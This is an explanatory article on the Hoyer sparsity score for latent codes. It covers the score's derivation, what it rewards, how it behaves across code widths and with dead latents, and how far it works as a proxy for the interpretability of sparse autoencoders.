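# The Hoyer sparsity measure for latent codes and its use as a proxy for interpretability

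## What is a latent code, and why measure how sparse it is?

The Hoyer score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how concentrated a vector's magnitude is in a few of its coordinates. Machine-learning researchers compute it on latent codes, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent their inputs, and often treat a high score as a sign that people can interpret the code. Whether a high score is good evidence of this depends on what "sparse" and "interpretable" mean for a latent code, and on why anyone expects the two to go together.

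### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an input x into a latent code z, a vector of d numbers called latents, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the sum of squared differences between input and output.

Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness 3 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 4 in the bottom row. An encoder that averages each row produces the code z = (3, 4), and a decoder that copies each latent to both pixels of its row rebuilds the image exactly. An image with 2 and 4 on top and 4 and 4 below has the same code, so the decoder returns the same output, now with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. The code loses the differences within rows. Real encoders learn their rule from data, and other rules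 would work equally well here. For example, an encoder could store the sum and difference of the two averages, (7, −1), from which a decoder could recover the averages.

Three quantities describe the size of a code. L0 counts its non-zero coordinates, L1 adds up their absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the vector's ordinary length. The code (3, 4) has L0 = 2, L1 = 7 and L2 = 5. An image with a top row of brightness 5 and a black bottom row has the code (5, 0), with L0 = 1, L1 = 5 and L2 = 5. The two codes have the same length, but L1 is smaller for the second because a single latent accounts for all of its length. The Hoyer score measures sparsity by comparing L1 with L2. L0 is a poor measure of sparsity for a code such as (5, 0.01), because it counts both latents although the second hardly matters.

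### Sparse coding, VAEs and SAEs

Sparse coding describes each input as a weighted sum of basis vectors in which only a few weights differ much from zero. The weights form the latent code. In *Non-negative Sparse Coding*, Patrik Hoyer, after whom the Hoyer measure is named, gives the usual objective as half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty on the weights, typically their L1 norm. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Multiplying every basis vector by ten and dividing every weight by ten would cut the L1 penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction, so Hoyer fixes each basis vector at length 1. He then tests the method on 3×3-pixel images built from six single bars and four double bars. The single bars alone can rebuild every image, so learning the double bars doesn't improve accuracy, but it makes the code sparser because a double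 bar then takes one active latent instead of two. With ten latents, his method recovered all ten patterns, while a comparable method without the sparsity term failed to recover even all the single bars.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ plus σ times Gaussian noise. Besides the reconstruction error, training penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution and a prior chosen in advance, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every latent. For one latent this penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the latent carries no information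 about the input, and 2 at μ = 2 and σ = 1. Without the noise and the prior term, the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) points out. A normal prior does not make codes sparse in Hoyer's sense, which requires weights whose distribution peaks sharply at zero and has heavy tails. A random draw also practically never lands on exactly zero, so L0 equals d for every sampled code, and comparing the sparsity of such codes requires a graded measure.

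In interpretability research, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) now usually takes as input the activations inside another network, most often a language model. Single neurons in such networks are often polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, which works as long as few concepts are present at once. An SAE therefore has more latents than input dimensions (4,096 latents for 512 neurons in the main run of *Towards Monosemanticity*) and keeps most of them at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) computes the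 code as z = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and adds a multiple of L1 to the squared reconstruction error. It fixes the lengths of the learned directions for the same reason as Hoyer. The TopK variant drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the K largest latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examined SAEs with fewer than 60 non-zero latents at a time, even though some had about 131,000 in total.

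### What "interpretable" can mean

In the SAE literature, "interpretable" usually describes single latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a latent interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of one concept, and they describe concepts in plain language. One of Bricken and colleagues' examples is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or fragments of words) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. But the latent is inactive on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", which a different latent responds to.

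For other authors, interpretability depends on how much a reader must take in to understand one input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) list the number of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, among the properties that may affect its usefulness. They also ask how that number interacts with the kind of chunk, since a whole prototype holds far more information than a single feature. Cunningham and colleagues tested something close to this. They took sentences in which a language model has to name the person who receives something, and edited the model's activations until its predictions approached those for a sentence with a different name. They needed fewer changes to get equally close when editing SAE latents than when editing principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. An autoencoder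 trained without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage.

Much of the work on VAEs has a different goal, disentanglement, in which each latent follows one underlying factor of variation in the data. For pictures of single objects, the factors might be size, position and colour. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made separating such factors a central aim of the field. Checking a code against the true factors requires data for which they are known, which in practice often means computer-generated images.

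A code can have one of these properties and lack the others. Every picture of an object shows some size, position and colour, so a code with one latent for each would be perfectly disentangled but not sparse. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, as sparse as a code can get, and still found neurons with mixed meanings. They explain this with a toy model in which one of four equally likely features is present, each feature is followed by a different token, and a single on-off neuron is used to predict that token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens,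 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. SAEs train on squared error, where this pressure need not arise, but the example shows that a low L0 does not logically imply one meaning per latent.

### The argument from sparsity to interpretability

Papers rarely write out in full why a sparse code should be an interpretable one. The argument has roughly these steps:

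1. Definition. A latent code is sparse when, for a given input, only a few of its latents are far from zero.
2. Empirical claim. A dataset as a whole spans many concepts, but any one input involves few of them. Peng and colleagues give this as the motivation for SAEs, and Bengio and colleagues list it among their general assumptions about the world.
3. Empirical claim. Concepts combine roughly by addition, each along a direction of its own. For neural networks this is the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find support for it as a statement about some concepts, and cite work that refutes it, for some models, as a statement about all of them.
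4. Empirical claim, with a theorem behind it. When inputs are sums of a few concept directions, training for accurate and sparse reconstruction yields latents that line up with the concepts.
5. Definition. A latent that is active exactly when one concept is present has one describable meaning, and a code with few such latents active gives a short explanation of its input.
6. Empirical claim. Of two codes, the one with the higher sparsity score is the more interpretable.

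The four-pixel images show how sparsity could make latents line up with concepts. Suppose that only one row is ever lit. The row averages are then (5, 0) or (0, 5). Their sum and difference are (5, 5) or (5, −5), which are equally accurate but never sparse. A preference for sparse codes selects the row averages, and the rows are also what a person would name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that many decompositions are equivalent without sparsity, but when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations of the code destroy its sparsity. However, the classical theorems assume a fixed set of directions and data that have the required form. An SAE has to learn its directions and its encoder together from the activations of a nonlinear network, so the theorems make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

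Ranking codes by a sparsity score relies on the last claim, which does not follow from the rest. If inputs contain a small number of concepts, the best code should have about that many active latents, and a sparser one may be worse. Sharkey and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary so large and sparse that it assigns one latent to each data point, which is clearly less interpretable. Hoyer's bars are a milder case, where a latent for a double bar makes the code sparser but a reader might equally prefer two single bars. *From Approximation to Emergence* places the best interpretability at intermediate sparsity. Sharkey and colleagues reject sparsity as a good proxy, although *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that two common SAE designs tended to be less interpretable with 128 active latents than with 32. Papers that only apply SAEs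 may not address the question. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, states as background that the latents are highly monosemantic.

### Why researchers want a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of one they care about but cannot easily measure. Interpretability depends on people, so the most direct test is to give experts the explanation and see whether they do their real work better with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank this test first, simplified tasks with lay people second, and evaluations that use a formal proxy and no people third. One of their examples of the third kind is showing that a method is sparser than its rivals, which they consider appropriate only if earlier experiments with people have shown that sparsity is the right thing to measure.

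Human experiments take time and money, and often need ethical approval. Researchers can also vary a model faster than they can run these experiments. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) relays the argument that small parameter changes can generate thousands of explanations, far more than human studies could assess. Paulo and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret each latent by hand in SAEs with millions of latents.

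Researchers now mostly use a language model for this job. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the model reads texts on which a latent is active, writes a description of the latent, and then uses the description to predict the latent's activation on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the latent's automated interpretability score. Among five latents they list from one SAE, the one for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description did not help predict activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a variant in which the model predicts only whether the latent is active in a given text, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

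Using language models to judge latents has become fairly cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the price of describing a million latents at $200. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about $0.003 per latent with GPT-4o and about $0.0002 with GPT-4o-mini. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) refines each description over four rounds, at $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o-mini and a projected cost of under $0.13 with frontier models. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, these per-latent prices come to between about $26 and $17,000. A researcher who compares dozens of SAEs pays that for each one, but for text models, cost alone is a weaker reason to use a sparsity score than it would be if people had to judge the latents.

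Sparsity is worth measuring mainly because the score needs no judge or labels, takes very little computation at each training step, and can even become part of the training objective. A language-model judge is itself a proxy for a human reader, and Cunningham and colleagues note that such judges sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them, so they relied on several signals, including reading the latents by hand.

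## How is the Hoyer score defined, and what does it reward?

The Hoyer measure began as a way to set the sparsity of a representation in advance. With an L1 penalty, as in sparse coding, the weight λ controls sparsity only indirectly, so users have to tune λ by trial and error to get the level they want. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) replaces the penalty with a constraint. The user picks a level between 0 and 1, and the algorithm holds the vectors at that level throughout training. This required a measure with fixed end points and a procedure for moving any vector to a chosen sparsity level.

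Hoyer wanted to control sparsity in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a data matrix V by the product of two non-negative matrices, W and H. If the data are images, each column of V holds the pixels of one image and each column of W is a basis image. As in sparse coding, the weights in the matching column of H form the image's latent code. Because NMF can only add basis images together, they often turn out to be parts of the objects in the pictures. On the CBCL face collection, NMF learns mouths, noses and eyes. On the ORL collection, where the faces are less well aligned, it learns features that cover the whole face. On patches of natural images, split into channels for positive and negative contrast, it learns round blobs rather than the edge and line filters used in most image processing. NMF usually produces sparse factors, but only as a side effect. Hoyer set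 out to show that controlling sparsity would fix the results on ORL and on natural images.

### From the norm ratio to the score

He wanted a vector with a single non-zero coordinate to score 1 and a vector with all magnitudes equal to score 0. The norm ratio R = L1/L2 takes its extreme values at exactly these vectors. For the lower bound, square L1:

L1² = L2² + 2 Σ |zᵢ||zⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j.

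The products are never negative, so L1 is at least L2 and R is at least 1. They all vanish only when no two coordinates are non-zero together, which leaves a single non-zero coordinate. The upper bound follows from the fact that the average of some squares is never smaller than the square of the average, since the difference is a variance. For the d magnitudes this means L2²/d ≥ (L1/d)², and therefore R ≤ √d, with equality only when all magnitudes are the same. The Hoyer score reverses the range from 1 to √d and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

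H = (√d − R) / (√d − 1).

With four coordinates, √d is 2 and the denominator is 1, so H is simply 2 − R. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, use a pair of four-coordinate vectors that shows what the score adds to the simpler measures:

| Code | L0 | L1 | L2² | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 3, 5] | 3 | 9 | 35 | 9/√35 ≈ 1.521 | 0.479 |
| [0, 2, 3, 4] | 3 | 9 | 29 | 9/√29 ≈ 1.671 | 0.329 |

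Moving one unit from the largest coordinate of the first code to its second smallest gives the second code. L0 and L1 stay the same, but L2 falls, so the score falls too. The score falls whenever an amount a moves from a coordinate of size p to a smaller one of size q, as long as a is less than p − q, because the transfer lowers the sum of squares by 2a(p − q − a). The comparison with rival measures covers the other criteria that Hurley and Rickard propose.

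Signs do not affect the score, because both norms depend only on magnitudes, so [0, −1, 3, −5] also scores 0.479. This has no effect on the non-negative codes of NMF or of an SAE with a ReLU. In a VAE, however, a latent might be negative for objects on the left and positive for objects on the right, and the score does not distinguish between the two directions.

Overall scale doesn't affect the score either. [0, 10, 30, 50] scores 0.479, the same as [0, 1, 3, 5], because both norms grow tenfold. A network can lower an L1 penalty by shrinking the whole code, but it cannot raise its Hoyer score that way. In *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning*, Thom and Palm (2016) consider the L1 norm's dependence on scale a significant disadvantage, since an L1 norm of 9 can't be used to judge a vector's sparsity without knowing its Euclidean length.

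The score is undefined for a zero vector, where R is 0/0. No value is a natural choice, because vectors along one axis score 1 and vectors with equal coordinates score 0, however short they are. This matters for SAEs, which can return an all-zero code for an input. If code adds a small constant to L2 to avoid dividing by zero, an all-zero code gets R = 0 and a score of √d/(√d − 1), which is above the intended maximum of 1.

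### Moving a vector to a chosen score

Solving the formula for L1 shows how to impose a score. A vector of length L2 has score H exactly when L1 = L2 · (√d − H(√d − 1)). Hoyer's algorithm takes an ordinary training step and then replaces each constrained vector with the closest non-negative vector that has the required L1 and L2. For example, to raise [0, 1, 3, 5] from 0.479 to 0.7 at the same length, L1 has to fall from 9 to 1.3 × √35, or about 7.69. The replacement works as follows:

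1. Add the same amount to every coordinate so that the sum is right. Here the amount is −0.33, which gives [−0.33, 0.67, 2.67, 4.67].
2. Move away from the point where all coordinates are equal (1.92 each), keeping the sum fixed, until the length is right. This gives [−0.71, 0.46, 2.80, 5.14].
3. If any coordinate is negative, set it to zero, keep it there, and repeat the procedure with the others.

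In this example, the second round makes the second coordinate negative too, and the third round ends at about [0, 0, 2.20, 5.49]. The method creates exact zeros, although the formula for the score has no term that counts them. Hoyer tested the method on vectors with up to 10,000 coordinates, and it never took more than 10 rounds. He had no general proof that it finds the closest vector. Thom and Palm later proved this for an improved version that never needs more rounds than the original.

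On the CBCL faces, Hoyer fixed the score of the basis images at 0.8, slightly above the average that plain NMF produces, and got facial parts much like plain NMF's. At 0.2, the basis images covered whole faces. On the ORL faces, where plain NMF had failed, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 turned whole-face features into parts. In these experiments he constrained the basis images, so the score measured how few pixels each one covered.

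Constraining the weights in H to a high score made the features more part-like for natural images and less part-like for the CBCL faces. For natural images, a score of 0.85 replaced the round blobs with oriented edges and lines. For the faces, a score of 0.8 gave whole faces instead of parts. Hoyer's explanation is that each weight then has to account for more of the image. He judged all these results by looking at the basis images. He states in his introduction that sparse encodings are easy to interpret, but he did not test this with readers.

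### How many coordinates are effectively active

When k coordinates have the same magnitude a and the rest are zero, L1 is ka and L2 is a√k, so R = √k and

H = (√d − √k) / (√d − 1).

For a code with 100 latents this gives:

| Equal active latents (k) | 1 | 4 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer score | 1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 |

The score falls linearly with √k. With 100 latents, going from one active latent to four lowers the score by 0.11, as does going from 81 to 100. A score of 0.5 corresponds to about 30 active latents, not 50.

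Since R² equals k in this case, it can serve as an effective number of active coordinates in general. For [0, 1, 3, 5] it is 81/35, or about 2.3, and for [0, 2, 3, 4] it is 81/29, or about 2.8. Both codes have three non-zero coordinates, but the second spreads its magnitude more evenly over them. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) proposes R² as a stable substitute for L0 in compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from a small number of linear measurements. Real signals rarely contain exact zeros, so their L0 is usually d. R² ranges from 1 to d, like L0 for a non-zero vector. It never exceeds L0, because the upper bound on R also applies to the non-zero coordinates alone, and it equals L0 only when all of them have the same magnitude.

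R² is also the reciprocal of the probability that two independent random picks land on the same coordinate, when each coordinate's chance of being picked is proportional to its magnitude. That probability is L2²/L1², which equals 1/k when there are k equal coordinates. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) uses entropy to derive a family of effective counts that includes R², with L0 at one end and L1 divided by the largest magnitude at the other. For [0, 1, 3, 5], L0 is 3, R² is about 2.3, and L1 divided by the largest magnitude is 1.8, so the effective number depends on how much weight one gives to the largest coordinates.

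Lopes describes R² as close to k when a vector has k large coordinates and many small ones. This is true only if the small ones are also small in total. For example, a vector with one coordinate of size 1 and 10,000 coordinates of size 0.01 has an L1 of 101, an L2² of 2, and an R² of about 5,100, although a plot of it would show a single spike. Its Hoyer score is 0.29. Low-level noise across a long code can therefore lower the score even when the code's few large latents form a clear pattern.

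Conversely, a code with no zeros can score high. For example, [0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 5] scores 0.94, while [0, 0, 1, 1] scores 0.59. For this reason, *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026), which uses the score to compare fitted models, describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". More precisely, the score measures how unequal the magnitudes are. For a fixed d, it depends only on their standard deviation divided by their mean. Zeros raise the score because they make the magnitudes more unequal.

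### Which coordinates raise the score when they grow

A small increase ε in the magnitude of coordinate j adds ε to L1 and about ε|zⱼ|/L2 to L2. Differentiating the score accordingly gives

∂H/∂|zⱼ| = (L1 · |zⱼ| − L2²) / ((√d − 1) · L2³).

The sign depends only on the numerator. Enlarging a non-zero coordinate raises the score if its magnitude exceeds L2²/L1 and lowers it if its magnitude is smaller. In [0, 1, 3, 5] this threshold is 35/9, or about 3.9, and only the largest coordinate lies above it. Adding one unit to each non-zero coordinate in turn confirms the rule:

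| Change | New code | New score (before: 0.479) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes 2 | [0, 2, 3, 5] | 0.378 |
| 3 becomes 4 | [0, 1, 4, 5] | 0.457 |
| 5 becomes 6 | [0, 1, 3, 6] | 0.526 |

The threshold is an average of the magnitudes, with each weighted by its own size. It is therefore at least the ordinary average, which is 2.25 here, and at most the largest magnitude. It also changes with the code. If the coordinate of size 3 grows while the others stay fixed, the score falls until that coordinate reaches about 4.33, then rises. The score exceeds its starting value only after the coordinate passes 6.13, by which point it is the largest in the code.

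Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, derive the same threshold for R² and minimise R² to remove weights from neural networks. Gradient descent on R² shrinks the weights below the threshold and enlarges those above it, whereas an L1 penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Datta, Liu and Beerel (2022), in *Hoyer Regularizer Is All You Need for Ultra Low-Latency Spiking Neural Networks*, call the threshold the "Hoyer extremum" and use it to decide which units of a network fire. Along any single coordinate, the threshold is the maximum of R², as the example of the growing coordinate shows, although they describe it as a minimum. They also observe that training pushes values away from it in both directions, which fits a maximum.

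A higher Hoyer score for a latent code need not come from fewer active latents. Suppose two latents out of four are active, each for a concept present in the input. The score is 0.59 when their activations are 5 and 5, 0.63 at 5 and 3, and 0.91 at 5 and 0.5. In all three cases, a reader has two latents to interpret. The score rises because one concept becomes fainter relative to the other, which may reflect only a change in the input.

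### Scores for inputs and scores for latents

The formula works for any list of numbers, not just a single latent code. The codes of n inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per latent. The score of a row measures population sparsity, or how few latents are active for that input. The score of a column measures lifetime sparsity, or how few inputs activate that latent, with n replacing d in the formula.

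The two terms come from neuroscience, where the same distinction applies to cells and stimuli. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, for example, uses lifetime sparseness for how selectively one cell responds to different odours, and population sparseness for how responses to one odour are distributed across cells. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with a formula by Vinje and Gallant. For non-negative responses, the formula equals (d − R²)/(d − 1), which is the Hoyer score with R and √d squared. It gives 0.56 for [0, 1, 3, 5], compared with Hoyer's 0.48, but the two measures always rank vectors with the same number of coordinates in the same order. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies the formula to the units of artificial networks,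 averaging population sparseness over stimuli and lifetime sparseness over units.

High values of one do not guarantee high values of the other. The following examples have four inputs and four latents, and every active latent has the same strength:

| Pattern | Score of each input | Score of each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Every input activates the same latent | 1 | 0 for that latent, undefined for the other three |
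| Every input activates a latent of its own | 1 | 1 |
| One input activates all four latents, the others none | 0 for that input, undefined for the other three | 1 |

In the first pattern, every code has the highest possible score, but the codes are identical, so they carry no information about which input produced them. The second pattern has the same average score over inputs, even though its active latent identifies the input. The argument that sparse codes are interpretable depends on both population sparsity, which keeps explanations short, and lifetime sparsity, which is needed for latents to stand for specific concepts.

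Hoyer motivates his measure with sparse coding, which concerns population sparsity. But when his method constrains H, it controls lifetime sparsity, because it fixes the score of each row, which holds one component's weights across all the images. One of his examples is a doctor who assumes that each disease is rare among her patients, though it may cause many symptoms. The 0.85 in his experiment on natural images is therefore a different quantity from a score of 0.85 for the code of a single image. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* likewise scores each factor across all samples, then averages over factors. This is useful in factorisation because doubling a factor's weights and halving its basis vector changes neither the product nor that factor's score, whereas the scores of individual samples generally change.

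The zero vector is also a problem when averaging across latents, because a latent that is never active has no lifetime score. *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity* sets negative responses to zero and computes a related measure only for neurons with at least one positive response. If researchers do the same for an SAE, the average excludes latents that are never active, so they need to report the number of these latents alongside the score.

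## How does the score depend on the number of dimensions?

The Hoyer score runs from 0 to 1 for codes of any length, but scores are not comparable across lengths. *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (Prokhorov, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as normalised by the number of dimensions and reports it for text VAEs with 32 and 768 latents. A score of 0.5 means an effective number of about 11 active latents out of 32, or about 206 out of 768. These two counts, and all figures below that have no named source, are calculated directly from the formula and are not published results.

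### Active fraction and active count

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by √d gives

H = (1 − R/√d) / (1 − 1/√d).

When d is large, the denominator is close to 1, so H is approximately 1 − R/√d, or 1 − √(R²/d). This approximation underestimates H by at most 1/√d, which is 0.008 for a code with 16,384 latents. Since R² is the effective number of active latents, R²/d is the effective fraction of latents that are active, and the score for long codes depends almost entirely on this fraction. If one latent in 16 is active, all equally strongly, the score is 0.785 for 512 latents, 0.756 for 16,384 and 0.753 for 65,536.

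SAEs usually keep the number of active latents small however wide they are, so the fraction shrinks as the width grows:

| Latents (d) | Score with 32 equally active | Score with 64 equally active |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.785 | 0.676 |
| 16,384 | 0.963 | 0.945 |
| 65,536 | 0.982 | 0.973 |

Going from 32 to 64 active latents doubles what a reader has to interpret, but it lowers the score by only 0.009 at the largest width in the table, compared with 0.108 at the smallest. Rounding can hide the smaller drop. With 65,536 latents, a reported score of 0.98 could correspond to an effective number anywhere between about 23 and 54. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. At that width, 32 equally active latents score 0.999 and 64 score 0.998.

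For a TopK SAE, k and the number of latents nearly determine the score. R², the squared ratio of a code's L1 norm to its L2 norm, never exceeds the number of non-zero latents, so a code with at most 32 of them out of 16,384 scores at least 0.963, even if the SAE is untrained. Training can only change the score within the range from 0.963 to 1, by changing how unequal the 32 activations are.

The square root in the approximation is easy to overlook. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains autoencoders by minimising the Hoyer density, 1 − H, and gives its maximum for a vector with k non-zero coordinates as k/d. The formula instead gives (√k − 1)/(√d − 1), so the maximum for 32 non-zero coordinates out of 16,384 is 0.037, while k/d is 0.002.

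### Adding zeros and adding copies

Adding two latents that are always zero turns the code [0, 1, 3, 5] into [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5]. R stays at 1.521, but √d rises from 2 to 2.449, so the score rises from 0.479 to 0.640. With enough zeros to make 100 coordinates, it reaches 0.942. Hurley and Rickard want a sparsity measure to behave this way because they think of the coordinates as people's wealth, and adding people who own nothing makes the distribution more unequal. But the extra zeros change nothing for someone interpreting the code, because the same three latents are active at the same strengths.

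Duplicating the whole code has a different effect. [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] scores 0.370, which is lower than the original. Both R and √d grow by a factor of √2, so R/√d stays the same, and the score changes only because of the 1 in the denominator. With more and more copies it approaches 1 − 1.521/2, or 0.239. (Hurley and Rickard's printed example of duplication, [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], repeats only the two smallest coordinates. It scores 0.540, so there the score rises.)

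In long codes the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Duplicating a code with 32 equally active latents out of 16,384 lowers its score from 0.963 to 0.961. Thom and Palm say that a sparseness measure does not need to be invariant under duplication, and at SAE widths the change is too small to worry about. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) need the invariance in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* because they compare networks with different numbers of weights. One version of their PQ Index is exactly 1 − R/√d, which gives 0.239 for [0, 1, 3, 5] and for any number of copies of it. But a vector with one non-zero coordinate then scores 1 − 1/√d instead of 1. The PQ Index still rises when zeros are added, from 0.239 to 0.379 in the example above. Hurley and Rickard prove that adding zeros must raise any measure that is unaffected by scaling and duplication and falls when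 magnitudes become more equal.

A longer vector can behave like one padded with zeros or like a duplicated one, depending on what the new coordinates are. A wider SAE with the same number of active latents is close to the padded case. Lifetime scores are closer to the duplicated case, because their dimension is the number of inputs, and new inputs from the same source activate a latent about as often as the old ones. For instance, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) computes the Hoyer density of each latent across a batch, so d is the number of samples times the sequence length.

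Batch size should therefore matter little for latents that are active often, but it can matter a lot for rare ones. For example, a ReLU latent that has the same positive value on one token in 10,000 and is zero on the rest has a lifetime score of about 0.99 over a large dataset. In a batch of 4,000 tokens, it is most likely never active, which leaves the score undefined. If it is active once, the score is exactly 1.

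### Dead latents

A dead latent contributes a zero to every code, so it raises population scores in the same way as padding. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports how many latents died in SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model for medical search. The scores in this table assume that all active latents are equally strong:

| Active latents | Dead latents | Score over all latents | Score over live latents |
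|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 0.926 | 0.912 |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| 256 | 374 (4.1%) | 0.842 | 0.839 |

The SAE with the fewest active latents has the most dead ones, and its score rises the most when they are included. Including them widens the gap between the top and bottom rows from 0.073 to 0.084. Adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error reduced their number at 64 active latents from 2,713 to 38 on average. Under the same assumption, the score over all latents stays at 0.926, although the SAE has about 2,700 more working latents.

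The effect can be much larger. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. If 72% of 8,192 latents are dead and only 64 are active, all equally, the score is 0.922 over all latents and 0.851 over the live ones.

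Simon and colleagues trace most of these dead latents to activation dimensions with a large, nearly constant value. Such a dimension shifts a latent's input by about the same amount every time, and if the shift is negative and large enough, the latent never activates. Subtracting the mean activation beforehand removes the shift. On ESM3, an SAE trained this way recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents. If both had the same number of equally active latents, the uncentred SAE would have the higher Hoyer score despite recovering fewer concepts.

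VAEs also leave latents unused. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a VAE for images of digits that used only 8 of its 16 latents. Setting the other 8 to zero did not visibly change the generated digits. The encoder's mean for an unused latent is close to zero, so in a code made of means, each unused latent adds a near-zero entry that raises the score. If the 8 used latents had means of equal size, the code would score 0.39 over all 16 latents and 0 over the 8 in use. In a sampled code, each unused latent instead contributes a random draw from the prior.

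### What a random code scores

A score of 0 requires all magnitudes to be equal, which almost never happens by chance. Suppose the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution. For large d, L1/d approaches the average magnitude E|z|, and L2/√d approaches the square root of the average square, √E[z²]. The score therefore approaches

H = 1 − E|z| / √E[z²].

| Distribution of each coordinate | E\|z\| / √E[z²] | Score for large d |
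|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | 0.20 |
| Laplace with mean 0 (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian with mean 0, passed through a ReLU | 1/√π ≈ 0.564 | 0.44 |

A ReLU sets half of the Gaussian values to zero, which halves both the average magnitude and the average square. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm therefore falls by a factor of √2, and the score of a random code rises from 0.20 to 0.44 without any learning.

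Dooms and Gauderis give the Gaussian baseline as a Hoyer density of 0.8, which agrees with the table. *Training Sparse Neural Network by Constraining Synaptic Weight on Unit Lp Sphere* (2021) derives the expected score for another family of distributions, based on gamma distributions, to predict how sparse a network's weights will be.

The baselines also hold up fairly well on real features. *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) reports the average of R²/d for image networks, some of which are trained to give their features a particular distribution. A network with a Gaussian target had an average of 0.6365, compared with a theoretical value of 2/π, or 0.6366. A network whose target was Gaussian values passed through a ReLU had an average of 0.341, compared with a theoretical 0.318, which corresponds to a score of about 0.42 instead of 0.44. The second network's features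 matched their target less closely than these averages suggest, because 73% of them were non-zero, compared with half in the target distribution. Scores can also fall below the Gaussian baseline. VICReg, one of the paper's comparison methods, had an R²/d of 0.795, or a score of about 0.11.

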